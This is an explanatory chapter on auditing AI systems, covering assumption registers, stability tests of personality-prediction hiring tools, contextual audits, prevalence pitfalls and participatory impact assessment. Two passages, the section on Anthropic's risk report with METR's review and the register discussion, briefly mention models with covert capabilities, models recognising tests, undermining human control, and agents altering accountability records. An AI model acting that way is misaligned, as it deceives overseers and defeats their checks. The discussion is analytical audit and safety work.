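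Perhaps the most useful finding for AI auditors is that most of the assumptions, 28 of the 35 listed by De Jong and colleagues, came before RIVM's calculation began. Saltelli and colleagues single out the increase in risk, which RIVM took from epidemiologists along with the assumptions behind it. An auditor who checked only RIVM's own steps, such as its figure of 0.49 children per home, would have missed the worst problems. AI developers are in a similar position when they take training data, labels or a ready-made model from somebody else.

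The workshop clearly set out how much had to be true before anyone could take the estimate of "0.4 to 0.5" literally. It did not show that the estimate was wrong, and the precautionary policy stayed in place. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *power lines and health cancer in adults* (2022) reports that leukaemia may also be more common among adults who live near the lines.

### A matrix for hiring tools

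RIVM at least published a chain of calculations. With a commercial AI product, an auditor may have to reconstruct the chain from a brochure. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2021), in *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle*, designed a matrix for doing this with hiring software. It leads the auditor from the tool's purpose to the ability it claims to detect, what it measures, and the belief that connects the two. They filled it in for four products from public information and historical research. The entry for Pymetrics, a tool that screens applicants with games, looks like this:

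| Element | Question | Pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | What is it called? | Pymetrics |
| Stage | Where in the hiring process do employers use it? | Screening |
| Goal | What should it find out? | Ability |
| Data | What does it measure? | Game scores of applicants and existing workers |
| Function | What does it do with the data? | Screens applicants in or out by how they play |
| Assumption | Why should that work? | Game performance predicts success in the job |
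| Epistemological roots | Where does this belief come from, and what do its critics say? | Eugenics: the idea that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it |

The stage matters because employers often use several tools in sequence. An auditor might remove all gender bias from software that ranks CVs, but if an earlier tool had invited mostly men to apply, the software would still be ranking mostly men.

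The last element is the most unusual and the easiest to misuse. An idea with an ugly history can still be correct, so an employer cannot judge from the word "eugenics" whether the games predict anything. The history is useful because it leads the auditor to objections others have already worked out. Sloane and colleagues also filled in the matrix for Codility, which screens programmers with coding exercises. The matrix makes it easy to see that Codility, whose function is almost the same as that of Pymetrics, relies on a much smaller inference, from writing code in a test to writing code at work. Sloane and colleagues present the matrix as a proposal and say that researchers still need to find out whether using it reduces harm.

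### Building a register of assumptions

An auditor can combine these methods into a procedure that works for most systems. The auditor first writes one sentence stating what users take the output to mean, such as "applicants who score 70 or more are more likely to do the job well".

The auditor then reads everything relevant to the sentence: sales material, technical documents, descriptions of the training data, and the original studies behind any borrowed number. Sloane and colleagues add trademark filings, in which American companies sometimes describe products they otherwise keep secret. For each step between the raw data and the decision, the auditor writes down what must be true for the step to make sense.

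Interviews can reveal assumptions that an auditor would otherwise miss. Developers can explain what they tried and rejected, and the managers who use the tool can explain what they do with its scores, which may not be what the developers intended. The auditor should also talk to whoever supplied the data, someone from the field where any borrowed numbers originated, and people the system has scored. It helps to ask developers "What else could you have done here?", because people often notice an assumption only when they have to describe an alternative.

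The results go into a register. Part of the one for the imaginary hiring tool might look like this:

| Assumption | Source | Influence | Pedigree | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' ratings reflect the quality of work | Personnel records | High | 1.5 | Ratings that do not match customers' complaints |
| Applicants play under equal conditions | Unstated; the auditor noticed it while watching applicants | High for beginners | 1 | Different scores on different devices |
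| The games record reaction times accurately | Vendor's laboratory tests | Low | 3.5 | A timing error large enough to change scores |
| A good recruit is one who stays for a year | Head of personnel | High | Value choice | No test; somebody has to decide |

Auditors use sensitivity analysis to measure the influence of the assumptions they can vary. Several people rank the others separately, then compare their rankings. Assumptions with high influence and a low pedigree come first, and the auditor should test them, replace them or warn users about them. Those with high influence and a good pedigree need only an occasional check, and those with little influence can wait, however low their pedigree.

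Auditors have to update the register when the system changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which deals with the security of AI agents, recommends attaching each assumption to the claims and evidence it supports. If the vendor replaces one of the games, the auditor can then see which claims have lost their support. The paper also warns that agents may alter the records people use to hold them to account, which is a good reason to keep the register where the agent can't edit it.

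Publishing the register can change whether people rely on a model. Saltelli and colleagues describe a case in which researchers listed 30 calculation steps and assumptions behind an estimate of the cost of a large nuclear accident. When stakeholders saw the list, they largely rejected the model as a guide to policy.

### Objections

No register of assumptions is complete. Five steps of arithmetic about power lines yielded 35 assumptions, so a language model trained on much of the internet must have far more, and Saltelli and colleagues concede that analysts can rarely prove they have found every source of uncertainty. Fixed criteria are also incomplete, but readers of a published register can at least see what is missing and add it. The auditor can reasonably stop when people from new backgrounds no longer name anything that would change the result. Even then, everyone may share an assumption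 that nobody names, as the modellers at Yucca Mountain apparently did.

A company could also use the method against its critics. Every finding of harm relies on assumptions, and the company could demand that a regulator prove them all. Saltelli and colleagues cite accounts of how tobacco companies exaggerated uncertainty in this way. Ranking the assumptions partly protects against this, because only those that could reverse the finding justify a delay.

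Scores depend on who takes part. Half of the people at the power-line workshop worked for KEMA, and the group set one assumption aside because nobody there had the expertise to discuss it. An epidemiologist later explained in an interview that the assumption made no difference to the result. No residents were present when the six experts scored how far stakeholders agreed with each assumption. Lo Piano and colleagues argue that NUSAP scores matter less than the thinking they prompt. That is fair if the scores only start a discussion, but not if an auditor with a limited budget uses them to choose which assumptions to test. In that case, the auditor should publish every vote with its reasons and have a second group, chosen differently, rescore the most influential assumptions.

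Finally, no test can settle a choice of values. The Dutch limit for new building near power lines, an average field of 0.4 microtesla, is partly such a choice. The workshop's participants knew of no biological evidence for or against a threshold and regarded the limit as a policy decision. Similarly, no experiment can show whether a call centre should prefer recruits who stay for years or recruits who are kind to customers. Recording such choices in a register still helps, because it keeps people from mistaking them for technical facts. An auditor can work out who would get an interview under each definition of a good recruit, but the employer, staff and applicants may well disagree about which definition to use.

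## How assumptions are tested

The auditor uses the last column of a register to record what result would overturn each assumption, then tests the assumption by trying to produce that result. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist at New York University, did this with software that interviews job applicants by phone and scores their "English competency". An employer who relies on the score assumes that it depends on the applicant's English. Schellmann found that the software also gave high scores to answers in German and Chinese.

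That result can be interpreted without statistics, but more often the discrepancy is a matter of degree, and the auditor has to decide how large it must be to count as a failure. Rhea, Markey and colleagues, including Schellmann, worked out a way to set that threshold in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring* (2022).

### Two tools that infer personality

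Humantic AI and Crystal estimated a job applicant's personality from a CV or a social media profile. At the time of the audit, Humantic AI reported that Apple, PayPal and McKinsey used it, and Crystal claimed that 90% of Fortune 500 companies used its products. Neither company distinguished hiring from other uses, such as sales.

Employers who hire with any personality test assume that the traits are real, that the test measures them and that they predict performance at work. Psychologists have argued about this for decades, and a review as early as 1965 found little evidence for the prediction. Rhea and colleagues left that argument alone and tested three narrower assumptions behind the vendors' own products:

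1. *Stable across formats.* The score does not depend on the file type or on other details that have nothing to do with the job.
2. *Stable across sources.* If the vendor treats a CV and a LinkedIn profile as interchangeable, they produce the same score.
3. *Stable over time.* The same input produces the same score later.

The researchers collected material from 94 participants. For each comparison, they ran the tool on two versions of the input, called treatments, that differed in one respect. They needed only enough access to submit inputs and read the scores.

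Two sets of scores can disagree in different ways. Suppose that four applicants each send a CV as a PDF and again as plain text:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the PDF | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Score from plain text, tool X | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Score from plain text, tool Y | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

With tool X, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1.0, so an auditor who checked only the correlation would miss that plain text adds 10 points to everyone's score. If the employer interviews anyone above 75, Cleo gets an interview only by submitting plain text instead of a PDF. With tool Y, the order reverses but the average stays at 65, so an auditor who checked only the average would miss the fault.

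Rhea and colleagues therefore checked both. For the correlation, they used the standards in Nunnally and Bernstein's psychometrics textbook, where 0.80 is acceptable for comparing groups, but decisions about individuals need at least 0.90 and ideally 0.95. If applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.80 means that about a third of people will get two scores more than 6.3 points apart. At 0.90 the gap is 4.5 points, and at 0.95 it is 3.2. Such errors tend to cancel out in a group's average, but they can determine whether an individual applicant makes the cut-off.

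For shifts in level, the researchers tested whether one treatment generally produced higher scores than the other. They had to allow for the number of traits tested, because 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. With *m* tests and the usual 5% limit, it compares the *k*th smallest p-value (the probability of a shift at least as large as the one observed by chance alone) with 0.05 × *k*/*m*, so an isolated result has to be much more extreme to count.

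A tool passed a comparison only if every trait had a correlation of at least 0.90 and no significant shift:

| What differed between the two inputs | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the CV | Fail | Pass |
| Whether the CV included a LinkedIn address | Not tested | Fail |
| Source: CV or LinkedIn profile | Fail | Fail |
| Nothing; same input resubmitted at once | Pass | Pass |
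| Nothing; same input resubmitted after 31 days | Pass | Fail |
| Date of the person's LinkedIn profile | Fail | Fail |
| Date of the person's Twitter account | Not applicable | Pass |

Crystal's most damaging failure is on file format, because whether a CV is saved as a PDF has no bearing on how extraverted its author is. Humantic AI failed on LinkedIn addresses for a reason few employers would have guessed. When a CV contained both an email address and a LinkedIn address, the software permanently linked the two, sometimes wrongly, and then ignored what was in the CV without warning.

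The failures on profiles from different dates are weaker evidence, because people update their profiles and the tool may have been responding to new information. Results near the threshold are also somewhat uncertain, since even with all 94 participants, an observed correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.85 to 0.93. Because one failing trait was enough to fail a comparison, a tool that reported more traits had more chances to fail.

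Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither tool could count as a valid testing instrument, because validity requires reliability. Passing every comparison in the table would not have shown that the tools were valid, since a tool that measured extraversion by counting the letters in an applicant's surname would pass them all. To show validity, a vendor would also need evidence that its tool's scores track personality and predict performance. Several tools of this kind use DiSC, a personality assessment whose publisher warns against using it to screen applicants.

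The results apply to the versions of the two products that the researchers tested. An employer considering either product now should test the current version, which is easier because the code is public. A longer account, *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022), also provides a software library for running similar audits on other systems.

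### When there is no agreed ground truth

Stability tests are convenient because the auditor doesn't need to know anyone's true personality. But the auditor can't tell whether a stable score is correct without something to compare it with, and sometimes every available benchmark is doubtful too.

*Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) suggests a *contextual audit* for such cases. The auditor picks one specific use of the system, learns how people there produce its inputs and use its outputs, and tests the system under the same conditions. In one of two studies the paper cites, judges rarely used a tool that predicted reoffending, so an audit of its scores would have revealed little about sentencing. In the other, child-welfare workers reduced a tool's racial bias by following its advice selectively, so audits of the tool alone overstated that bias.

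Their own example is motion capture, in which cameras track markers on a person's body and software infers the position of the skeleton. Studios use it for films and games, and other organisations use it for physiotherapy and for monitoring safety at work. Its measurements are hard to check because it isn't always clear what they refer to. Forearm length, for example, could mean the length of either of two bones, neither visible in a living person, or the distance between two points on the skin, which changes with posture and soft tissue.

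Harvey and colleagues compared motion capture with a tape measure, but did not assume that the tape was right. They borrowed the principle of *symmetry* from sociologists of science, who analyse rival theories in the same way whether or not they believe them. An auditor applying it treats each measurement as provisionally true and works out what would follow. Before measuring anything, the researchers asked five questions, adapted from Sloane and colleagues' matrix for hiring tools, about both methods:

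| Question | Motion capture | Tape measure |
|---|---|---|
| What does the method capture and infer? | It captures markers on the body and infers the skeleton's position and motion | It captures distances between landmarks on the body and infers the size of body segments |
| How does it make these things measurable? | Cameras locate the markers, and a mathematical model of the body supplies the skeleton | A person finds the landmarks with the help of a public-health guide |
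| How have people established ground truth? | First by dismembering corpses or putting pins into living people's bones, later by comparing new systems with old ones | With standard units, and landmarks that anthropologists chose and that others later used to identify criminals and for eugenics |
| What does that ground truth assume? | Everyone has the landmarks of the mostly male research subjects and a standard amount of soft tissue | Landmarks are equally easy to find on bodies of every shape and size |
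| What harm could result in this use? | Films and games may misrepresent people who are not male or not thin | People far from the average may get worse measurements, which others may use against them |

The researchers spent part of the summer of 2023 at a motion-capture studio at New York University. The operators calibrated the cameras carefully, then trusted the measurements unless something looked obviously wrong, such as an elongated neck. They assumed that correct calibration works for every body and that a bad measurement is visible. To test these assumptions, the researchers measured 24 people with both methods and remeasured 12 of them about a month later.

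For each body part they took the difference between the two measurements, *d*, and their average, *m*, and fitted this equation:

*d* = *a* + *b* × *m* + terms for session, body mass index (BMI), weight and sex

If *b* is zero, the methods disagree by the same amount for small and large measurements. The other terms show whether the disagreement varies with factors such as sex. A constant gap, *a*, did not count as a failure, which is reasonable when two methods may start and stop measuring at slightly different points.

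Most comparisons gave consistent results. The researchers found no significant variation in the relationship between the methods by sex or between sessions. Motion capture measurements taken a month apart also mostly agreed, except for wingspan and shoulder width, where the difference grew with the size of the measurement. The clearest exception between the methods was shoulder width, on which they disagreed more for people with narrower shoulders, regardless of which other variables the researchers included in the equation.

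They also report that the disagreement over standing height grew with height and BMI and shrank with weight. This result is less reliable, because it appeared only when the equation included height, BMI and weight together, and BMI is calculated from height and weight. For a participant of median height and weight, the published effects almost cancel out, so an extra centimetre of height at the same weight would change the expected disagreement by about a hundredth of a centimetre.

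An auditor who questions both measuring methods equally will not blame the cameras for the shoulder result too soon. Posture may distort a tape measurement across the back, or the software may locate narrow shoulders inaccurately. The auditor cannot determine which from this study, but a later one could add a third method for people with narrow shoulders.

Harvey and colleagues call their results exploratory because they ran many regressions on few people and were new to both methods, so their data include their own mistakes in placing markers. One researcher measured most of the men and another most of the women, so any difference found between the sexes might have come from how the researchers measured. The favourable results also need caution, because a simple comparison of 11 men with 13 women reliably detects only gaps of roughly 1.2 standard deviations or more and could easily miss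 smaller ones.

Treating two measures symmetrically is a good starting point, but an auditor who has a reason to trust one more should state it. In the health-cost case, medical spending and diagnosed illness were both imperfect measures of patients' needs, but illness was plainly closer to what the hospital cared about. Harvey and colleagues accept that an audit meant to confirm a fault may still need a more explicit ground truth.

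### Four patterns in the Global South

The data an auditor would like to use as ground truth may also leave people out. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) report this and other faults in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, drawing on evaluations by Eticas, an auditing organisation. They found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia in ten years, and attribute the shortage to funding. The four patterns they describe rely heavily on one audit, of a Latin American government's model for identifying children at risk. Eticas delivered that audit in 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it and the country remains unnamed, so outsiders cannot check the findings.

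The model scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables. Officials described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. The developers tried five possible targets and chose this one because the model predicted it best. A child who suffered serious harm would not count as a case if the agency had never noticed them.

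The model scored children aged 16 and 17, and children without information about their parents, every month, although neither group was in the training or test data. An auditor can find this fault without access to the model's internals by comparing the groups in the training data with the groups who receive scores.

The developers had left out whether a child was indigenous, presumably to prevent bias. Indigenous children still received higher predicted risk scores than other children, since a model can pick up similar information from other variables. Leaving the variable out mainly made the difference harder to monitor. A higher score doesn't by itself prove bias, because the groups may face different risks, but an auditor without the variable can't investigate either possibility.

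The remaining pattern concerns claims of good performance that collapse once the auditor considers prevalence, the share of people who are true cases. Suppose that a tool has 95% *sensitivity*, meaning that it flags 95% of true cases, and 95% *specificity*, meaning that it clears 95% of everyone else. A government uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 1% are true cases:

| | True cases | Everyone else | Total |
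|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Cleared | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged people, or 16%, are true cases. In general:

share of flagged people who are true cases = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the vendor had tested the same tool on a sample in which half the people were true cases, the share would have been 95%. Both figures are correct, but a caseworker should expect results like the first.

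The child-welfare model's advertised score was an AUC of 0.94. This means that, given one child who was later separated and one who was not, the model scores the first higher 94% of the time. The AUC does not measure how many of the model's warnings are correct, or how many cases it misses at the cut-off that triggers an alert. At that cut-off, the model detected 73% of the children who were separated. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want officials to tell caseworkers this detection rate instead of the AUC.

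Caseworkers also need to know how many warnings are false. About 3 in 1,000 children were separated from their families, and the model flagged the 5% of children with the highest scores. Among 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated, and the model would flag 5,000, including about 219 of those 300. Roughly 4% of flagged children would therefore be separated, so a caseworker who assumed every flag was correct would usually be wrong. The flags are still useful because a flagged child is about 15 times as likely as the average child to be separated.

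Differences in prevalence can also complicate comparisons between groups. Eticas audited Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospitals when patients are deteriorating and was trained to predict death in hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of its positive predictions were correct for men and 39.3% for women. Women in the full sample died less often than men (12.3% against 17.4%), and a lower death rate reduces the share of warnings that are correct even if a model works equally well for everyone. The figures on missed cases are more informative because prevalence does not affect them in this way. The disparity ratio for missed cases was 1.43 for women aged 18 to 39, outside the auditors' acceptable range of 0.8 to 1.25.

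### What a safety claim rests on

Developers of the most capable AI systems make claims about disasters that have not happened, so auditors have no outcomes to check those claims against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which roughly means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post about the report, Anthropic set out this argument more formally than its arguments about the other two threats in the report, automated research and chemical and biological weapons.

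The argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, or that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. This amounts to a register of assumptions, though the developer compiled it itself.

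In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, published an outside assessment of the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

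An argument that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe may fail for its successor, whereas some of an argument based on the developer's reliable safeguards might still apply. Because METR's reasoning relies on limited capability, it gives less reassurance about future models than the word "low" suggests.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. To see why this matters, suppose an auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is safe, and that 95% of safe models pass a certain test. If 80% of dangerous models also pass, a pass raises the chance that this model is safe to only about 83%. If 5% of dangerous models pass, the chance rises to almost 99%, though the developer would report the same success in both cases.

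The review, which METR describes as relatively lightweight, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR states that Anthropic did neither and that no conclusions changed. Examples in the internal version that were missing from the public one led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

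Earlier in the year, METR had questioned a different kind of evidence, a survey Anthropic had used. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. An argument based on such a survey assumes that respondents can make accurate estimates, and an auditor can test that assumption by comparing their answers with measurements.

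Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready to talk about auditing such claims. AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark. This is a strong objection to treating METR's review as a pass, but a weaker one to the review itself, which helped show where the evidence was thin. A claim that something is "somewhat unlikely" becomes testable once its author gives a probability and says what observation would lower it.

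### Judging an audit of assumptions

An audit can include many tests that no system would fail. An auditor can check for this by running each test on a deliberately broken version of the system. If the auditor shuffles the applicants' scores at random before comparing the two treatments and the tool still passes, the test is worthless. A small sample can also make a test almost impossible to fail, so the auditor should state the smallest fault that each test could reliably have found.

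Auditors should set the threshold for failure before they see the results. Rhea and colleagues took theirs from an existing textbook, and Harvey and colleagues registered their analysis plan before looking at the data. But a threshold is of little use if people can't agree on whether a system has crossed it. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. When a threshold changes, readers need to see the results under the old one as well.

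Finally, a second team should reach the same result. Both Rhea and colleagues and Harvey and colleagues published their code, which lets others find errors in the calculations. But rerunning that code on the same data will reproduce any mistake in the design. A second team learns more if it starts from the written assumption, chooses its own treatments and recruits its own participants. If Crystal's scores changed with the file format only for the first team's CVs, the cause might be how that team converted its files.

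## How affected people can decide which impacts are assessed

The researchers who tested Crystal and Humantic AI decided for themselves which faults to look for. A rejected applicant might have cared more about whether a human would read an appeal than about file formats. Supporters of participation give three reasons for having the people a system affects help choose what the auditor measures.

Deciding what counts as harm is partly a value judgement, like deciding what makes a good recruit. For example, somebody has to choose whether a welfare office may delay payments to three honest claimants to catch one more false claim.

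Affected people also know things developers don't. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) points out that even safety engineers, who set out to consider many groups, mostly hear from insiders with expert knowledge. Affected people understand a system differently, and they can often tell that it is hurting them even if they have no technical or legal training. *Which Humans?* (2025) gives the example of software that helps decide where to place children in care. If developers leave out caseworkers, foster families and the young people themselves, the resulting decisions may endanger the children and drive caseworkers out of their jobs. Sensitivity auditors similarly ask for an "extended peer community", in which people without formal expertise help to judge a model.

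The last reason is moral. People who bear a risk have a claim to help define it, whether or not they know anything useful about the software.

These reasons justify giving affected people different amounts of power. If harm is partly a value judgement, engineers have no special authority to decide what counts as harm, but neither do claimants, because taxpayers have values too. The argument that affected people know things developers don't supports consulting them, but it would weaken if panels kept naming only harms that developers had already listed. The moral argument would still hold in that case, and it is the best reason for letting people vote on which impacts are assessed as well as give their views.

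### From being informed to holding a veto

"Participation" can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to stopping a project. The easiest way to tell what an organisation is offering is to ask what happens if the participants say no:

| Degree | In a welfare office that is choosing which impacts to assess | If claimants object |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | The office tells claimants which impacts it will assess | Nothing has to change |
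| Consulted | The office asks for comments, then writes the list | The office may change the list |
| Deciding jointly | Claimants hold some of the votes on the list | They win if they have enough votes |
| Holding a veto | The list needs the claimants' approval | The office has to revise it |

The same people can have different powers over different decisions. A panel of claimants might have the final say on which impacts the auditor measures, while the office only consults them on whether to buy the software. A good argument for this combination is that adding an impact requires some extra measurement, whereas a veto over the whole system can hurt other people with an equal stake in it. For example, software that reads medical scans may worry the patients whose images train it, but if they vetoed it, patients waiting for a diagnosis could lose its help.

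### The relevancy matrix

Once people have said what matters to them, an auditor has to connect it to something measurable. Brown, Davidovic and Hasan (2021), in *The algorithm audit*, propose doing this with a table. The auditor first establishes what the audit is for and how people use the system, since the same software can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. The rest of the method has three parts:

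1. *Interests.* The auditor lists everyone the system could affect and what each of them has at stake. Groups such as "students" or "loan applicants" need subdividing, because the same system may treat their members very differently.
2. *Metrics.* The auditor assesses features of the system that could matter ethically. Brown and colleagues list 13, which cover bias, effectiveness, transparency, direct impacts such as the potential for abuse, and security.
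3. *Relevance.* For each interest and each metric, the auditor asks how much a poor result on the metric would threaten the interest. The answers form the *relevancy matrix*.

The auditor then looks for metrics with a poor score and high relevance. In the researchers' example, software grades students' essays. Bias against some social groups has high relevance to a student's interest in equal treatment and low relevance to the student's privacy. How openly the school collects and uses data has high relevance to privacy and medium relevance to equal treatment.

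An invented welfare office can show what happens when affected people add to the list. Its software scores applications for income support, and investigators check the ones it flags before the office pays anything. (Amsterdam has tried a real model for screening welfare applications.) Out of 10,000 applications, 400 come from people who aren't eligible. The software flags 1,000 applications, including 300 of those 400. It is therefore right about 9,200 of the 10,000, or 92%, which the office rates as good. It also flags men and women, and people of different ethnic backgrounds, at similar rates. Officials draw up this matrix, with the score for each metric in brackets:

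| Interest | Accuracy (good) | Societal bias (good) | Data security (good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers: money goes only to eligible people | High | Low | Low |
| Claimants: equal treatment | Medium | High | Low |
| Claimants: privacy | Low | Low | High |

No metric has a poor score, so the auditor has nothing to report. Then the office shows the matrix to a group of claimants, who ask why it doesn't mention rent. People whose applications are under investigation get no money, and their landlords don't wait. None of the three columns covers waiting time, and neither does any of the 13 metrics in Brown and colleagues' list. The auditor has to add a row for the new interest and a column for a new metric:

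| Interest | Accuracy (good) | Societal bias (good) | Data security (good) | Waiting time for eligible claimants (poor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers: money goes only to eligible people | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Claimants: equal treatment | Medium | High | Low | High |
| Claimants: privacy | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Claimants: paying the rent on time | High | Medium | Low | High |

The auditor now finds that 700 eligible people had to wait, typically for 40 days instead of five. Those who needed an interpreter typically waited 60 days, so the new column also shows unequal treatment that similar flagging rates had hidden. For someone with rent to pay, the 92% accuracy matters less than the fact that 70% of the people under investigation are eligible. The office could fix most of this by paying people while it investigates, without changing the software.

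Brown and colleagues call their method a sketch, and it has no step for consulting stakeholders. An auditor could simply imagine the stakeholders' interests and produce the first table. In a blog post also titled *The Algorithm Audit*, Brown (2021) explains that keeping interests separate from metrics forces the auditor to think explicitly about each stakeholder. That helps, but the officials in the example overlooked the rent even though they had thought about claimants.

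An auditor who wants a system to pass can also rate a metric as of little relevance because the system does poorly on it. Brown and colleagues want these ratings to be as independent as possible of the test results. Affected people could set the ratings before the tests begin.

### A proposal for NHS medical images

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, worked out a full process for involving patients. England's National Health Service (NHS) was planning a national collection of X-rays and other scans that companies and researchers could use to train and test AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) proposed that anyone who wanted the data should first go through seven steps:

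1. *Reflection.* The applicant's team spends three to five hours filling in a template. It describes the best and worst cases, who could be harmed, and how important, urgent, hard to fix and hard to detect each harm would be.
2. *Filtering.* The committee that controls the data rejects forms that are incomplete, full of jargon or describe an unacceptable risk to patients or clinicians.
3. *Workshop.* Between eight and 12 patients and members of the public discuss the applicant's answers and add impacts of their own.
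4. *Synthesis.* The applicant revises the form in response.
5. *Access decision.* The committee reads the new form alongside an independent account of the workshop, then grants or refuses access.
6. *Publication.* The NHS publishes the completed assessment with the name of someone who will answer questions about it.
7. *Revision.* The applicant updates the assessment after any significant change to the system, and in any case after two years.

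Canada's questionnaire relies on officials to describe their own system. Here, outsiders question the developers, and a committee can refuse them something they need.

The workshop lasts three hours. The developers explain their system in plain English for 20 minutes and answer questions for another 20. Participants then spend up to an hour listing possible impacts, with help from an independent expert. The developers stay quiet during this time unless the facilitator asks them for a fact. Finally, the participants group the impacts and vote on which matter most. A rapporteur writes an account of the discussion, and the participants check it. Participants later have two to four weeks to comment on the applicant's plans for dealing with the impacts, and they can say whether they would allow the system.

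The rapporteur's account is probably the best feature of the design, because it makes leaving out an awkward complaint risky for the applicant. If the account differs significantly from the applicant's revised form, the committee can send the form back or refuse access.

The institute originally wanted applicants to run their own workshops. It changed its mind because interviews showed that small companies lacked the resources, and because applicants would have a reason to play down criticism. The NHS asked whether it could hold workshops only for selected applications if it received too many. The institute advised against this at first, since picking out the risky projects would mean guessing what the workshops were supposed to reveal.

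The patients' power is limited, however. The workshop is a consultation, and the committee decides by majority vote. Only two of its 11 members represent patients, and the institute concedes that this may give them too little influence. The draft rules also allow the committee to meet without either patient representative, though they require at least one independent member with biomedical expertise and one with expertise in social science.

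The cost is modest for a company developing a medical product. For five applications, the institute estimates £13,800 to £20,700 in payments to participants and £5,000 to £7,000 for recruitment and administration. The estimate for payments looks too high because it assumes that all 30 panel members attend all five workshops, while the design allows at most 12 at each. If 12 people attended each workshop and then reviewed only that applicant's plans, the payments would be about £6,200 to £9,400. With recruitment and administration, the total would be roughly £2,200 to £3,300 per application, excluding staff and venues.

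The institute proposed this process before the national collection existed, and it says the evidence for such assessments is mostly theoretical. The NHS's *Governing the use of data for AI* describes a trial of the process for access to existing images, such as a collection of chest scans from COVID-19 patients.

### A practical protocol

An organisation can adapt the NHS design to other systems, with a few changes that give participants more control over the list of impacts.

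1. **Start while the main decisions are still open.** The organisation tells participants in writing what it has already decided and what they can still change. "Should we use software for this at all?" belongs on the list of open questions.
2. **Recruit the people with most to lose.** The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a panel to reflect the range of people a system may affect, without necessarily matching the population statistically. A welfare office could recruit through advice centres, hostels and disability groups, and should look for people who gave up on an application as well as those who completed one. Someone other than the developer should make the selection.
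3. **Pay for all the time involved.** The institute suggests £20 to £30 an hour, including reading and follow-up. People may also need child care, travel or an interpreter. If participants receive benefits, the organiser must make sure that the payment won't reduce them.
4. **Brief people without steering them.** The institute's induction takes two hours and includes practice on example systems. An independent expert should lead it, because participants who learn about a system only from its developer will tend to see it as the developer does.
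5. **Ask for participants' concerns first.** The NHS workshop begins with the applicant's presentation and works from the applicant's scenarios, which may narrow the discussion. Participants can write down their own concerns before they see anyone else's.
6. **Record dissent.** Votes can decide which concerns the auditor examines first, but they shouldn't remove anything from the list. If one person in 12 uses a screen reader and can't complete the form, the other 11 may not consider it a priority. The record should give the reasons for minority views, and participants should approve it.
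7. **Answer every concern in writing.** The organisation says whether it accepts, rejects or will test each concern, who is responsible and by what date. Participants can reply, and the organisation publishes both sides.

The written answers for the imaginary welfare office might look like this:

| Concern | Office's answer | Reply from the panel of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants fall behind on their rent | Accepted. Payments will continue during investigations from 1 March. | All satisfied |
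| The software may flag hostel residents because they share an address | We will test this and publish the result by 15 April. | All agree to the test; two want the office to ignore these flags until then |
| Letters about investigations read like accusations | Rejected. The law fixes the wording. | Nine accept this; three want a friendlier covering letter |

A written reply makes it harder for the office to quietly ignore a concern, and it gives an outside auditor a list of promises to check. The office is still free to disagree with the people who raised concerns.

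### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

European law will soon require many organisations to assess a system's impact on people, though it leaves them free to do so without talking to those people. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act concerns *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, as opposed to the companies that build it. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of most of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their purpose, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits. The duty falls on:

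- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services;
- any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt, and so are most private employers that use hiring software, although the Act treats such software as high-risk.

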